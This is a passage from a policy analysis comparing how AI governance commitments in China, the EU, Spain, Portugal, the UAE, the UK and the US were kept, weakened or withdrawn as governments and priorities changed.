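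The plan was an instruction to ministries and local governments. Citizens could not sue under it, but officials carried out much of it. An expert committee issued governance principles in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021. Binding rules on recommendation algorithms followed in 2022, and binding rules on synthetic images and sound followed in January 2023. Rules on generative AI and on ethics review came later that year, and a requirement to label AI-generated content took effect in September 2025.

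A technical document from February 2024 added numerical standards to the safety assessment. Providers of public chatbots must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. By the end of 2024, the national internet regulator had registered 302 generative AI services.

This system has changed what developers do, as anyone can see by asking a Chinese chatbot about a banned political subject. In the first stage of a 2025 enforcement campaign, officials also took action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that offered services without the required registration.

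But the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and most of the assessment's 31 listed risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. China has kept its promise to create safety assessments, but it has not shown that it can control the dangers that most frontier AI researchers worry about.

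China has had no change of ruling party since 2017, so its commitments have not been tested by one. But its rules have changed as economic priorities shifted. A draft of the generative AI rules in April 2023 would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, published three months later as the government tried to revive growth, requires them only to take effective measures to improve the data's quality. The State Council included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. In 2025 it replaced that entry with a looser promise to advance legislation for AI's healthy development.

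### What Europe's auditors found

The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, reported on the Commission's AI plans in May 2024. The plans, from 2018 and 2021, promised rules for trustworthy AI and much more investment. The Commission had made good progress on the rules and had increased its own research spending. But private investment had not grown alongside it as planned, and the gap in AI investment between the EU and the United States more than doubled between 2018 and 2020.

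The auditors also criticised how the Commission measured success. It had not updated its investment targets since 2018, had set vague goals for what the spending should achieve, and did not systematically track the results. The Commission controlled its own research budget and could propose laws, but it had little control over the national governments and investors who were meant to provide most of the money. Plans were carried out best where the body making the promise could keep it without relying on others. A plan that assigns most of the work to others ought to set out what happens if they fail to do it.

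Since then the EU has enacted the AI Act and created the AI Office, a lasting institution with legal powers. In February 2025 the Commission also made a larger investment promise, announcing a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. That total again includes money the EU does not have. Some of the planned construction is going ahead, and by October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers.

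Other commitments have suffered from the new emphasis on competitiveness. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to help people harmed by AI win compensation. It would have let courts, in some cases, order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Commission had kept its promise to propose a law, but victims got no help from it.

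The same concern for competitiveness led to the Digital Omnibus, which proposed postponing the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule. One plausible explanation is that thousands of European firms would have to comply with the high-risk rules, while the heaviest duties on general-purpose models fall on a few companies, most of them American.

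### Digital-rights charters in Spain and Portugal

Spain and Portugal adopted charters of digital rights within two months of each other in 2021. Both cover AI, but only Portugal's is a law.

The Spanish government's Carta de Derechos Digitales states that it does not have "carácter normativo", meaning that it is not legally binding. Its article on AI calls for systems that people can audit, trace and explain. It also says that people should be able to ask for human intervention and challenge automated decisions. People can enforce these rights only where another law grants them.

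Civio, a transparency group, sought the source code of BOSCO, a program that the Spanish government uses to decide who qualifies for cheaper electricity. Civio had found that the program wrongly rejected some applicants. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access. The court based its decision on the right to public information under the constitution and the transparency law. The charter expressed the same ideal, but Civio could have won without it.

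Spain's legislature has given the charter limited legal effect. A 2022 statute on equal treatment names it and provides that public authorities will encourage algorithms designed to reduce bias, where technically feasible. This wording leaves officials plenty of room to do nothing. Spain also has a national agency to supervise AI, which began work in 2024, but its power to punish companies comes from the AI Act and Spanish legislation rather than the charter.

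Portugal's charter is Law 27/2021, an ordinary statute that parliament can repeal. Under Article 9, authorities and companies must tell people when a decision that significantly affects them was made using algorithms. These decisions must be open to appeal and audit, "in the terms provided by law". That phrase weakens the article considerably, because a judge may look for another law to supply the procedure. No court appears to have published a judgment based on Article 9.

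The most controversial part of the Portuguese charter was Article 6, which defined disinformation, let citizens complain about it to the media regulator, and called for the state to support fact-checking bodies and seals of quality. Critics feared it could lead to official censorship. The president asked the Constitutional Court to examine the article, and in 2022 parliament repealed the definition, the complaints procedure and the support for fact-checkers. This left little more than a general statement that the state must protect people from disinformation.

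Parliament removed the provision that named a regulator and assigned concrete tasks, but kept the much vaguer Article 9 on AI. Critics of the removed provision had good reasons, since a state that decides what is true can abuse that power. Still, a clause's survival is weak evidence of its success. The centre-right government that replaced the Socialists in 2024 also left Article 9 alone, perhaps because it had caused no problems for anyone.

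### The UAE's twelve principles

The United Arab Emirates published its Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence in 2024. Its twelve principles include safety, privacy, transparency, human oversight and technological excellence. The twelfth is a commitment to treaties and applicable laws, which adds no duty for companies because they must already obey applicable laws. The charter sets no penalties and assigns no regulator to enforce it.

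No court or agency appears to have relied on the charter. A better test of its influence is the conduct of the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi that builds the Falcon models. In December 2025, more than a year after the government endorsed safety and transparency as national principles, METR's list still did not include the safety framework that the institute had promised at the Seoul summit. If a charter does not influence a laboratory that the state funds, it is unlikely to influence a foreign company.

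The UAE can make binding rules, and has done so in Dubai's international financial centre, which has its own courts and data protection law. Since 2023, the centre has had regulations on companies that process personal data with autonomous systems. A bank there would worry more about those regulations than about the charter.

### Changes of government and of priorities

| Commitment | What changed around it | What happened |
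|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty for large models | Trump replaced Biden in 2025 | Trump revoked it on his first day |
| US AI Safety Institute | The same | It continues under a new name and mission |
| US lists of government AI uses | Two changes of president | Congress and both presidents kept them |
| UK institute | Two changes of prime minister, one of party | It continues under a new name with more money |
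| UK frontier AI bill | Labour gave priority to growth and investment | Ministers postponed it |
| China's general AI law | The government gave priority to growth | It left the State Council's legislative plan |
| EU directive on AI liability | The Commission gave priority to competitiveness | The Commission withdrew it |
| Portugal's article on AI | A centre-right government replaced the Socialists | It remains in force, apparently unused |

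Legal form explains part of this pattern. Trump could end the reporting duty by executive order because Biden had created it that way, and the lists of AI uses became more secure once Congress put them in a statute. But the British and American institutes both survived without a statute. Three of the failures in the table never became law, so their opponents did not need to repeal them.

The burden on companies seems to explain more. An institute that tests models for free is useful to developers, who learn about flaws before hackers do, and to ministers, who get expert advice. Developers have more reason to lobby against a reporting duty, a liability rule or a power to halt releases. Labour kept the institute but delayed the bill within the same few years and under the same economic pressures. That makes the comparison more persuasive than one between countries, though the bill also faced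 separate difficulties, such as the quarrel over copyright.

Commitments often had to change purpose to survive. The British institute gave up work on bias, and both institutes replaced "safety" in their names. Someone who cared mainly about discrimination could fairly say that the commitment had not survived. The change did less damage to the control of dangerous models, since tests for hacking and biological weapons fit easily within security work.

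Incidents can also revive a neglected commitment. The Trump administration returned to collecting information from developers after the summer's break-ins, and Burnham made his speech after an attack on Britain's welfare department that officials suspected AI tools had enabled. But Trump did not restore the earlier reporting rule and Burnham did not announce the promised bill, although both already had texts or plans that their officials could have built on.
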